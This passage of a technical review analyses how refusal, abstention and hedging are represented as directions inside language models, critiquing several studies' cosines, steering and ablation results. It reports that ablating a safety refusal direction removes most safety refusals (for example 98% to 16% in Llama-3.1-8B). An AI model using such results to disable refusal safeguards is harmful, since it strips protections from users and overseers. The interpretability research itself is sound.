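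Steering and removal tests can give conflicting results. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two internal signals is strong. Adding either signal produces refusals, so the two look interchangeable, but removing one leaves the other still able to cause refusals, which makes them look separate. If the model instead refuses only when both signals are strong, removing either one stops the refusals, while adding one alone may have no effect.

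Wang and colleagues tested adding and removing directions for two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The safety contrast compared harmful with harmless requests. The other contrast used only harmless questions, each followed by a refusing or a willing response that the model had written on instruction. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from 200 pairs per contrast with each of three methods. They added these directions while the models answered 50 harmless questions. They tested removal on four sets of 50 prompts, some with harmful requests and some with an instruction to refuse everything.

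A single direction was enough to both induce and suppress safety refusals, and further directions added little. When a model was instructed to refuse everything, removing this direction had little effect on its refusals of harmless questions. A response can evidently sound like a refusal without depending on the safety direction.

For the contrast between refusing and willing responses, adding directions and removing them gave different results. In Llama, the effect of adding directions levelled off at about three with one extraction method, but removing as many as five was ineffective on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, removing directions changed refusals but also made the text less coherent.

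Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal outside safety contexts has a richer geometry. They may be right, but they extracted the refusal directions at the end of finished responses, where the activations may represent a refusal already written rather than the decision to refuse. All five directions could therefore fail even if one good direction exists. Because the study used two models and 50 prompts per set, its result is best taken as a clear example of why testing the effect of adding a direction can't replace testing the effect of removing it.

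Another problem with ablation is that it sets the projection to zero, which may not be where plain answers lie. In the earlier example, where direct answers averaged 4 along the refusal direction, ablation would move even those answers an average of 4 units away from refusal. A hedging experiment can avoid this by setting every projection to the average of the plain controls instead. If hedging falls under ordinary ablation but not under this version, the cause may be that ordinary ablation moved the projections past the level of plain answers.

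### Testing the shared and specific parts separately

When the cosine is intermediate, the researcher can divide the hedging direction into a part along the refusal direction and a perpendicular remainder. For a hedging vector of length 1 and a cosine of 0.35, these have lengths of 0.35 and 0.94. Steering with each part separately, at its natural length and again with both scaled to the same length, can have several outcomes:

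- If the remainder raises hedging and leaves refusals alone, hedging has a component of its own, and the overlap explains the effect on refusals.
- If only the part along the refusal direction raises hedging, the hedging direction works through the refusal axis.
- If the remainder still raises refusals, it influences them by a route that the cosine doesn't register.

Completing the test requires splitting the refusal direction in the same way, into a part along the hedging direction and a remainder. The two splits can give different results, because hedging might depend entirely on a component that plays only a small role in refusal.

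Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared across their 11 categories and features specific to some of them. For each category, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered. A small set of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number appeared in only one or a few. Some features in this larger group corresponded to a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

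Steering with the average of each category's top ten features reproduced the usual trade-off, in which refusals of harmful and benign prompts rise together. Random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects. This supports a shared core, but each top ten could include both core and specialised features, which the experiment doesn't separate. Some of the shared features also seemed to represent harm in one dataset and the model's limited capabilities in another. If a hedging direction and a refusal direction share a feature, a researcher should check which texts activate it in both settings before naming it "caution".

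### Why similar effects don't prove one axis

Suppose that b is a score for some behaviour, such as the log-odds of refusing. Its gradient g is the vector of slopes that shows how fast b changes when each coordinate of the activation changes. For a small push of strength a along v:

change in b ≈ a × (g · v)

To first order, only the component of v along the gradient g matters, so the perpendicular component can vary freely. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* states this result for all of a model's output scores at once, with a matrix of slopes in place of g.

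Take a gradient of (1, 1)/√2 and three directions of length 1:

(1, 0): effect 1/√2 = 0.71

(0, 1): effect 1/√2 = 0.71

(−0.6, 0.8): effect (−0.6 + 0.8)/√2 = 0.14

The first two directions have a cosine of 0 and equal effects. The directions (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of −0.6, yet both raise the behaviour, and pushing five times as hard along (−0.6, 0.8) makes their effects equal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions that each have a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient can have any cosine with each other from −0.98 to +1.

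The argument also explains how the refusal direction r can increase hedging even when its cosine with the hedging direction h is negative. The effect of r on hedging depends on its dot product with the gradient for hedging, not with h. The difference-in-means vector h is the average difference in activations between hedged and plain answers, while the gradient gives the changes in activations that would make the model hedge more. These two vectors can point in different directions, so r can have a negative dot product with h and a positive one with the gradient.

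The non-identifiability paper tried to demonstrate this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. It compared a difference-in-means vector with the first principal component for five traits, including formality and sentiment. The cosines ranged from −0.54 (sentiment in Llama) to +0.32, but the two vectors led to similar trait scores, with average differences of at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

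That pair is less striking than it looks, because a principal component's sign is arbitrary and the same component could have produced a cosine of +0.54. The comparison also has no unsteered baseline, so it can't rule out that both vectors barely change the output, in which case their effects would be similar whatever their cosine.

In another test, the researchers added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector and found little change in trait scores. But in Qwen, a perpendicular vector of matching length shifted the next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did. These vectors therefore changed the output a great deal, in ways the trait scores mostly did not reflect. The mathematical point doesn't depend on these experiments, but they show that a coarse score can make different interventions look alike.

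For larger pushes, the gradient changes as the activation moves. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal steering, accounts for this by averaging gradients taken at increasing strengths between the unsteered and fully steered activations. Two directions with equal effects at low strength can have different effects at higher strengths, because they move the activation into regions with different gradients. Matching dose-response curves are therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than a match at a single strength, but they do not prove that the vectors are aligned.

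### Transfer between vectors that don't align

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* studies several kinds of steering vector. The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. They checked whether the models' written reasoning acknowledged the cue, and built vectors to make it do so more often.

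Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, where it raised acknowledgement from 62% to 89% of responses on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The effect depended much more on the dataset the researchers tested a vector on than on the dataset they built it from. When they tested a vector on a different dataset, its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for that dataset, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the data it came from. Measuring both effects on the same test questions inflates the 0.97, but a substantial correlation remained when the researchers measured them on separate halves of the questions.

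In Gemma-3 12B, the vector from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, increased acknowledgement on MMLU although its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. The researchers conclude that similar behaviour doesn't require a shared direction.

However, the researchers extracted and applied the two vectors at different layers, layer 3 for BBH and layer 10 for MMLU. The layers in between may rotate the change made at layer 3 towards the MMLU vector. Projecting the resulting change at layer 10 onto that vector would test this. If the projection is large, the two interventions may share a direction at layer 10, despite the low cosine between the original vectors.

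One comparison of construction methods avoids this problem by using a single layer. The difference-in-means vectors were almost perpendicular to vectors trained by gradient descent, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value. On MMLU, all four methods raised acknowledgement by 24 to 28 percentage points. But the cosines come from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the difference-in-means vector raised acknowledgement by only 6 points, with an interval that included zero. Similarity between effects is not very informative when the effects are this small.

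The study's list of experiments includes no steering with random directions, which would help to explain why tripling the strength hardly changed the effect in Gemma-3 12B. If adding a random vector of the same size also made the model mention cues more often, the agreement between perpendicular vectors would show only that the model is sensitive to disturbance, and nothing about what the vectors represent. The researchers also tried only positive strengths. Subtracting the vectors would be another good test, since subtracting a real direction should make the model mention cues less often.

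In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for a cue about the grader and a cue about an unethical tip have a cosine of −0.84, but this is no evidence that they are opposites, because the sign changes with the method and layer. The researchers note the value without interpreting it, and they are right to be cautious. The vectors come from layers 33 and 15, and steering with them changed acknowledgement by only +2 and −1 percentage points. When the researchers built vectors for the same two cues from template responses at a common layer, the cosine was +0.91, though shared template wording could account for much of that value.

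Here too, probe accuracy didn't predict the effect of steering. On GPQA, the cue that probes detected best in Gemma-3 12B (AUROC 0.66) had a steering effect of 1 point, while another cue, with an AUROC of 0.64, had the largest effect, 18 points. A comparison of hedging and refusal should therefore report classifier transfer and steering transfer separately.

### Why a right angle doesn't prove independence

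Later layers can mix the hedging and refusal directions even if the two are perpendicular at one layer. Suppose the activation is (2, 1), with refusal on the first coordinate and hedging on the second, and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second. The activation becomes (2, 3). If the researcher removes refusal before that layer, the activation is (0, 1), and the layer leaves it unchanged. Removing refusal therefore lowers the resulting hedging coordinate from 3 to 1.

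Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction that affects refusal but is exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means refusal direction. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions with one direction removed and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

This led them to propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Applied to a hedging direction h and a refusal direction r, it requires that at every layer considered:

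cos(x, r) = cos(x with h ablated, r)

cos(x, h) = cos(x with r ablated, h)

Here x is the activation in an ordinary run, and the ablated versions come from a run in which the researcher removes the direction at each layer. The comparison therefore includes effects that build up across layers.

Removing a direction from an activation shortens it, which can change its cosine with a second direction even if the two directions are perpendicular. For instance, (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.8 with the second axis, but removing the first coordinate raises the cosine to 1. The test therefore shouldn't require the cosine to stay exactly the same. A single direction usually accounts for little of an activation's length in a large model, so this distortion should be small, and measuring projections instead of cosines avoids it. With either measure, the change should be compared with the change from removing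 random directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for directions that met the new standard as closely as possible by penalizing any change in these cosines. They found several that barely influenced one another and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new direction had a weaker effect than those before it. Removing several together had a larger effect than removing one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers, however, brought no improvement, which suggests that those directions mostly reflected one mechanism.

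In the search, the researchers trained every direction on the same target responses, which they generated using the original difference-in-means direction. This may have limited how different the mechanisms could be. The standard also covers only removal, so adding one direction could still affect the other.

These directions are independent inside the model, but all of them influence the same behaviour. A hedging direction and a refusal direction could be related in the same way, with each increasing both behaviours through a separate mechanism. To check this, a researcher would ablate the refusal direction while the model answers factual questions and track the projection on the hedging direction through the later layers, then ablate the hedging direction on borderline requests and track the projection on the refusal direction. If neither projection changes more than it does when a random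 direction is ablated, the two directions are separate at those layers, even if steering with either one makes the model both hedge and refuse more often.

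## What studies of refusal, abstention and uncertainty have found

Four studies from 2026 compare safety refusal with declining to answer for other reasons, such as missing knowledge or an unclear question. All four use difference-in-means directions, but the cosines between directions range from about 0 to about 0.8. The choice of prompts probably explains most of this spread, because the same model can produce a cosine near either end of that range. None of the studies measures hedging in answers that a model does give.

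### Four comparisons

Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* reports the lowest cosines. Aaliyan used contrastive pairs of prompts to extract one direction for safety refusal and one for epistemic abstention. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between them averaged 0.049 and never exceeded 0.183. At the top layer for safety refusal, the cosine was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B.

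Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for abstaining: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and harm. They used a language model to build prompt pairs by changing one or two phrases in a fixed template. For example, a question about the release date of the 2006 film *Casino Royale* becomes ambiguous without the year. A question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* becomes unanswerable when the title is replaced with an invented one. A request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan becomes harmful when the topic is changed to picking a front-door lock. They computed the direction for each reason from 64 pairs, at the last token of the prompt. For the directions that steered Qwen3-4B most effectively, the cosine was 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm.

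*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports much higher values. Its data consist of 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one set, the prompts ask how to find the phone number of a character in a novel (a knowledge refusal), a named neighbour (a safety refusal), the Library of Congress (the knowledge control) and the building's management office (the safety control). The researchers kept a set only if all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered the other two. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a version of each that the researchers had fine-tuned to refuse on both grounds. At the layer where the knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.699 and 0.794. Two newer models gave 0.721 and 0.781, and a separate set of 125 matched examples gave 0.756 in one of those two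 models.

Joad and colleagues found intermediate values, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 among their 11 directions. Those directions cover several kinds of safety refusal, along with requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as human. Missing knowledge isn't a separate category, so the non-safety directions are only partly comparable with the epistemic directions in the other studies.

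| Study | Contrast | Controls | Layer | Models | Cosine | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Safety refusal; epistemic abstention | Paired prompts | Every layer | Llama-3.1-8B; smaller checks on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Mean 0.05, maximum 0.18 | Ablation, probe |
| Itai and colleagues | Harmful requests; invented entities; ambiguous questions | Same template with a phrase changed | Largest steering effect, chosen separately for each direction | Qwen3-4B; steering also on Llama-3.2-3B | 0.09 to 0.19 | Adding and subtracting |
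| *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* | Sensitive requests; invented or unverifiable targets | A minimal edit of each prompt | Highest cosine | Three models and their fine-tuned versions; two newer models | 0.70 to 0.79 | Classifier transfer, adding |
| Joad and colleagues | 11 categories of non-compliance | One pool of benign prompts for ten of the 11 | Fixed after validation | Gemma-2-9B for cosines; interventions also on Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B | Typically 0.4 to 0.6 | Adding and ablating |

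### Why the cosines differ

The explanations below are inferences from the designs, except where a paper tested the point.

The choice of model can't explain much of the spread in cosines. Three of the studies include Gemma-2-9B. The cosine between its directions for safety refusal and knowledge-based abstention is 0.12 in one study and 0.71 in another. In the third, the cosines between safety and non-safety directions range from −0.06 to 0.72.

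Layer selection matters less than it seems to. Reporting the layer with the highest cosine favours a high value, but the same rule gives only 0.183 in Aaliyan's study and 0.79 in the other. In the matched sets, the cosine also stayed elevated after peaking a quarter to half of the way through the models. Itai and colleagues compared directions from different layers (20 for ambiguity, 19 for missing knowledge and 17 for harm), which may make their figures a little low.

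Noise is also an unlikely explanation for the low cosine. If the true cosine were 0.75, both directions would need a reliability of about 0.25 to produce an observed cosine of 0.19. Directions that unreliable would probably not have steered the model as well as these did.

The controls are a more promising explanation. Ten of the 11 directions in Joad and colleagues' study use benign prompts from one dataset, WildGuardMix, as the negative set. As shown earlier, a shared negative set gives a cosine of 0.5 when the three means are equally far apart, and 0.5 is the middle of the study's typical range. The table groups the safety directions by the source of their prompts and uses the study's published matrix to average each group's cosines with the four non-safety directions. Those four all take their positive prompts from a dataset called CoCoNot and their negative prompts from WildGuardMix.

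| Source of the prompts to refuse | Source of the benign prompts | Average cosine with the non-safety directions |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | XSTest | 0.12 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 0.24 |
| SorryBench (four directions) | WildGuardMix | 0.48 |
| CoCoNot | WildGuardMix | 0.64 |

All these directions are meant to represent safety refusal, but their average similarity to the same four non-safety directions varies fivefold. It is lowest for the XSTest direction, which shares no data with the non-safety directions, and highest for the safety direction that shares both datasets with them. Differences between the source datasets probably explain much of this pattern.

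The WildGuardMix row shows that a shared negative set doesn't always give 0.5. Harmful and benign prompts from one dataset are probably closer to each other than either is to CoCoNot prompts. Suppose that the two WildGuardMix means are a distance a apart and that the CoCoNot mean is a distance b from both:

cos = (a² + b² − b²) / (2ab) = a / (2b)

If a is half of b, the cosine is 0.25, close to the 0.24 in the table.

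The directions depend on the type of refusal as well as on the source dataset. Joad and colleagues labelled their clusters by dataset to check for the effect of source, and the CoCoNot safety direction grouped with the other safety directions. Its average cosine is 0.85 with the SorryBench directions and 0.64 with CoCoNot's non-safety directions. Sampling noise is small, since repeated estimates for any one category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99.

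Itai and colleagues tested how mismatched sources affect steering by computing a second set of directions from independently collected datasets, such as AdvBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for harmless ones. At the same strength, these directions changed abstention less than those computed from template pairs. This is consistent with mismatched datasets adding components unrelated to abstention, although the test measured steering effects, not cosines.

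### Similar controls and similar refusals

The matched prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* avoid mismatched sources, but they may raise the cosine in another way. Let K and S be the mean activations for knowledge and safety refusals, and let C and E be the means for their respective controls. The dot product of the two directions is:

(K − C) · (S − E) = K · S + C · E − K · E − C · S

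The researchers worried that shared templates might explain the similarity, so they compared the activations directly. At every layer, the two kinds of control were more alike than the two kinds of refused prompt. In Llama, for instance, the cosine was 0.938 between the controls and 0.898 between the refused prompts. They concluded that templates don't explain the similarity between the refusals. That seems right for the activations, but the dot product of the directions also includes C · E, so very similar controls can help raise it.

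The controls may be similar because the instructions for writing both kinds favour public institutions and official services, such as the Library of Congress and the management office. Both directions may therefore include a difference between individuals and institutions that is unrelated to refusing.

If the controls were identical and the means were equally far apart, the cosine similarity would be only 0.5. With identical controls, reaching 0.70 or 0.79 would require the two refused sets to be closer to each other than to the controls. This could reflect a shared refusal signal, as the researchers conclude.

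It could also mean that some of the knowledge questions look unsafe. The two refused prompts in each set request the same kind of thing, and the 20 topics include malware, weapons and self-harm. A model might refuse a question about an invented malware tool both because the tool doesn't exist and because the question is about malware. The behavioural filter required a refusal but didn't check the reason. A human review of 75 sets confirmed that the intended grounds were distinct, but the models may still have refused on other grounds. One could test this by sorting the knowledge refusals by the reason the model gave, then recomputing the cosine without those that mention harm.

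The filter itself may account for some of the gap between studies. Suppose that missing knowledge shifts the mean activation by k, harm shifts it by s, and refusing shifts it by f, with all three equally long and at right angles. If the model refuses every prompt in both positive sets, the directions are k + f and s + f:

cos = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

If it refuses every harmful request but abstains on only 30% of the unanswerable questions, the first direction becomes k + 0.3f:

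cos = 0.3 / (√1.09 × √2) = 0.20

The 213 matched sets correspond to the first case. Itai and colleagues filtered their pairs for quality but not for the model's response. Qwen3-4B, without steering, answered some of the questions on which it should have abstained. Their direction for missing knowledge may therefore contain less of the refusal component. Recomputing the direction from only the questions on which the model abstains would test this.

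Joad and colleagues provide direct evidence that a refusal direction can depend on which prompts are contrasted. In Gemma-2-9B, they computed one direction as refused harmful prompts minus answered benign prompts, and a second as refused benign prompts minus answered benign prompts. Both could reasonably be called a refusal direction, but their cosine was only about 0.10. Noise explains little of this, since repeated estimates had average cosines of 0.92 for the first direction and 0.77 for the second. When they built the harmful-minus-benign direction from XSTest instead, its cosine with the second direction rose to 0.39. Two researchers could therefore compare the same abstention direction with "the refusal direction" of the same model and get different cosines.

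### Removing the safety direction

Aaliyan's strongest evidence comes from ablation. In the most effective setting, removing the safety direction from Llama-3.1-8B reduced safety refusals from 98% to 16%, a fall of 5.6 in log-odds. Epistemic abstentions rose from 82% to 88%, or 0.5 in log-odds, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. Abstentions had plenty of room to fall from 82%, so this is good evidence that they don't depend on the safety direction in this model.

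The reverse test is much less informative because ablating the epistemic direction had only weak effects, even though a linear probe could separate the epistemic prompts perfectly at the selected layer. Aaliyan also checked whether compressing the model's weights to about four bits each changed the result. The compressed model's directions had cosines of 0.994 (safety) and 0.978 (epistemic) with the originals, so rounding errors don't explain the low cosine between the safety and epistemic directions. A different set of prompts might still change it.

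Other models give different results. Joad and colleagues ablated a safety direction built from a curated sample of WildGuardMix. In Gemma-2-9B, this stopped 96% of content-policy refusals but only 25% of refusals of requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanising. In Qwen-7B, it stopped 92% and 76%. Removing a safety direction can therefore affect mostly safety refusals in one model and most refusals of any kind in another. (The non-safety requests here differ from Aaliyan's epistemic questions, so the results don't contradict each other.)

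A direction's failure to suppress refusals is also weak evidence that two types of refusal are separate. Joad and colleagues computed another direction from WildGuardMix that stopped only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, compared with 75.8% for the curated one. Both directions contrasted harmful with benign prompts from the same dataset, so the quality of the examples must matter a great deal. Most of the 11 category directions also had little effect in Gemma, even on safety refusals.

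The paper's case for a shared core of refusal relies partly on a direction from mixed sources. In the main results, removing it stopped 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 81.1% in Gemma and 69.5% in Llama. According to the appendix, the Qwen figure comes from the curated WildGuardMix direction, and the other two are the best of five attempts with a recipe that selects short questions and clear refusals. Simply taking three prompts from each category gave averages of 35%, 46% and 38%. Mixed directions still did better than most single-category ones, but the advantage of mixing alone is smaller than it appears in the main results.

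### Steering across types

Itai and colleagues found cross-effects between directions with low cosines. In one example, they asked Qwen3-4B who played an invented character in a film. The unsteered model did not recall any such character. After they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who does not exist. Random directions of the same length caused no clear change in abstention, so the effects seem specific to the concept directions.

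Steering along the ambiguity direction changed abstention on questions about invented entities but not on harmful or harmless requests. Steering along the harm or missing-knowledge direction changed all three kinds of abstention. The researchers note that the ambiguity direction has a lower cosine with the harm direction than with the missing-knowledge direction, which would explain why steering along it affects abstention due to missing knowledge more.

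The harm direction affects ambiguous questions, but the ambiguity direction doesn't affect harmful ones. The cosine between the two directions can't explain this asymmetry. At any given layer, equal pushes along either direction change the projection onto the other by the same amount. The asymmetry must therefore come from how later layers use the signals, the choice of prompts or the measurement.

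The measurement could explain some of this difference. Before steering, Qwen3-4B refused all the harmful requests and very few of the harmless ones. With rates this close to 100% and 0%, a modest effect of the ambiguity direction could go unnoticed. Abstention rates on the other questions were less extreme, so changes there were easier to detect.

In the matched-prompt study, steering by adding either direction generally increased refusals of both kinds of control prompt. The effect was largest in the fine-tuned Llama and small in the fine-tuned Gemma. This is consistent with the two directions sharing a component, but the researchers never subtracted the directions, so they did not test whether either type of refusal depends on the other's direction. They also counted refusals with a list of phrases that includes "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry", so a complete answer containing one of these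 would count as a refusal.

### Same refusal rate, different reasons

Joad and colleagues also measured how often each steering direction produced the kinds of reply described earlier. They steered the model along each direction on 25 harmful prompts that it already refused, then used a language model to sort the responses by the reason given. With the direction from humanising requests, Gemma cited its limited abilities in all its refusals. With the direction from incomplete requests, it treated the prompt as unclear in 76% of refusals. With the safety directions, it cited safety or ethics in 56% to 100%, depending on the direction. The steering therefore changed the model's explanation more than its decision.

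The pattern is weaker in the other models. In Llama, safety was the most common reason, at 48%, even with the direction from humanising requests. In Qwen, 60% of responses with the direction from incomplete requests didn't refuse. The matched-prompt study found a similar effect on wording. The part specific to knowledge refusals led to talk of missing information, and the part specific to safety refusals led to talk of safety, but the study illustrates this with a single pair of prompts.

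At a strength of 60, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 94% of the harmful prompts, but the directions differed more on benign prompts. The safety directions made it refuse 96% to 100% of these, compared with 47% to 71% for the non-safety directions. At a strength of 30, the safety directions already made it refuse 56% to 82% of the benign prompts, so a non-safety direction needs roughly twice the strength to cause a comparable number of unnecessary refusals. We would expect about this difference if a single component drove these refusals and the non-safety directions had half as much of it.

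### Classifiers that transfer better one way

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found that probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way round. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls classified knowledge refusals and their controls with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86. In the other direction, accuracy was only 0.58 to 0.63, where chance is 0.5. The same imbalance appeared in the newer models, on the separate set of examples and when the researchers reversed the order of fine-tuning.

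The researchers suggest that safety refusal relies more on the shared component, whereas knowledge refusal relies more on a component of its own. They may be right, but there are two simpler possible explanations. First, probes separated knowledge refusals from their controls with an accuracy of 0.95 to 0.96, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 for safety refusals. Knowledge refusals and their controls may therefore be further apart relative to their spread, which would be enough to make transfer unequal, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.3. Second, the threshold may be misplaced. Reporting the AUROC instead of accuracy would rule this out.

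The paper also splits both directions into a shared part and a specific part, but this adds nothing to the cosine. The researchers define the shared direction as the line halfway between the two directions, each scaled to length 1. If the cosine is c, the lengths of the parts are:

shared part = √((1 + c) / 2)

specific part = √((1 − c) / 2)

For cosines of 0.70 and 0.79, the shared part has a length of 0.92 and 0.95, respectively, and the specific part 0.39 and 0.32. The paper reports these values as evidence of a large common component, but two directions at right angles would still have a shared part of 0.71. The split is also the same for both types of refusal, so it can't show that one of them relies more on the shared part.

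In the paper's account, the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason in later layers. The evidence that the commitment comes first is mainly the high cosine in the early and middle layers. To show that the reason comes later, the researchers projected both shifts at every layer onto the part of the last layer's shift that is specific to knowledge refusals. Both projections stayed near zero for most of the network and then separated, with knowledge refusals positive and safety refusals negative.

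The signs at the last layer have to be opposite because the two specific parts are defined as exact opposites. The late timing of the separation is more informative, especially since it also appeared with reference directions from several other layers. But the researchers didn't scale the projections by the length of each shift, so a general growth in activations could exaggerate the late separation.

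The output vocabulary gives some independent support. When the researchers passed the final-layer directions through the output layer, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions had "based" and "presently" at the knowledge end and "legal" and "privacy" at the safety end. This suggests that the last layer represents both a refusal and the reason for it, though it doesn't show that the model computes the refusal first.

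### Kinds of uncertainty

Different epistemic reasons for abstaining may not share a direction either. Missing knowledge and ambiguity about which fact the user wants are both reasons to doubt a model's answer. In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found a cosine of 0.163 between the directions for these two reasons, slightly lower than the 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm.

The ambiguity direction may be harder to estimate. The researchers measured how far apart the two sets in each contrast were, relative to the spread within them. This ratio peaked at 2.65 for harm and 1.15 for missing knowledge but did not rise notably for ambiguity in the middle layers. Their explanation is that the changed phrase contains the invented name or harmful action, while an ambiguous question may only lack a year. A noisy ambiguity direction would have low cosines with all the others. But its cosine with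 missing knowledge rises in deeper layers as its cosine with harm falls, so the different reasons for abstaining may become more distinct with depth.

The four non-safety directions from Joad and colleagues have higher cosines with one another, from 0.46 to 0.80. But they come from the same two data sources, so the higher cosines don't establish a common signal for uncertainty. The direction from indeterminate requests is also slightly closer to the CoCoNot safety direction (0.72) than to the direction from incomplete requests (0.69).

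Language models may also handle missing knowledge and ambiguity through different mechanisms. Itai and colleagues cite earlier research that found a refusal circuit in one language model that is on by default until features for familiar entities switch it off. On this account, the model declines questions about unknown entities because nothing has switched the circuit off. An ambiguous question usually names familiar things, so it would switch the circuit off, and the model would need some other signal to prompt a request for clarification.

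In one steering example, Qwen3-4B confidently gave a date when asked about a bill concerning the Pledge of Allegiance, although the question didn't identify the bill. After the researchers added the ambiguity direction, the model asked which bill the user meant. This counts as an abstention in their scoring, although the model neither admitted ignorance nor hedged an answer.

A hedging dataset can mix these sources of doubt in the same way. Some hedges reflect a half-remembered fact ("probably 1932"), while others reflect an unclear question ("if you mean the 2006 film, then November"). A comparison with refusal should therefore use a separate hedging direction for each source of doubt, at least until we know how similar those directions are.

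### Hedging and safety refusal

No published study seems to have directly compared a safety refusal direction with a direction for hedging in answers that don't abstain. Itai and colleagues list only the other three studies here as related work covering several reasons for abstention, and none of the three is about hedged answers.

The most closely related studies described earlier leave the same gap. Ji and colleagues' direction mixes hedges with abstentions, and the persona study's evasive instructions mix hedges with refusals. Du and Hu's impossibility direction concerns recognising a flawed question, which a model can do without hedging.

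Abstention can't stand in for hedging in this comparison, even if the two turn out to be similar. Suppose that abstention has a cosine of a with safety refusal and b with hedging. The cosine between hedging and safety refusal can then be anywhere in this range:

ab ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

No study has measured b, so this example assumes b = 0.7. With a = 0.75, as in the matched-prompt study, the cosine between hedging and refusal could be anywhere from 0.05 to nearly 1. With a = 0.05, close to Aaliyan's average, it could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.75, so the published results would not determine its sign even if hedging and abstention were strongly similar.
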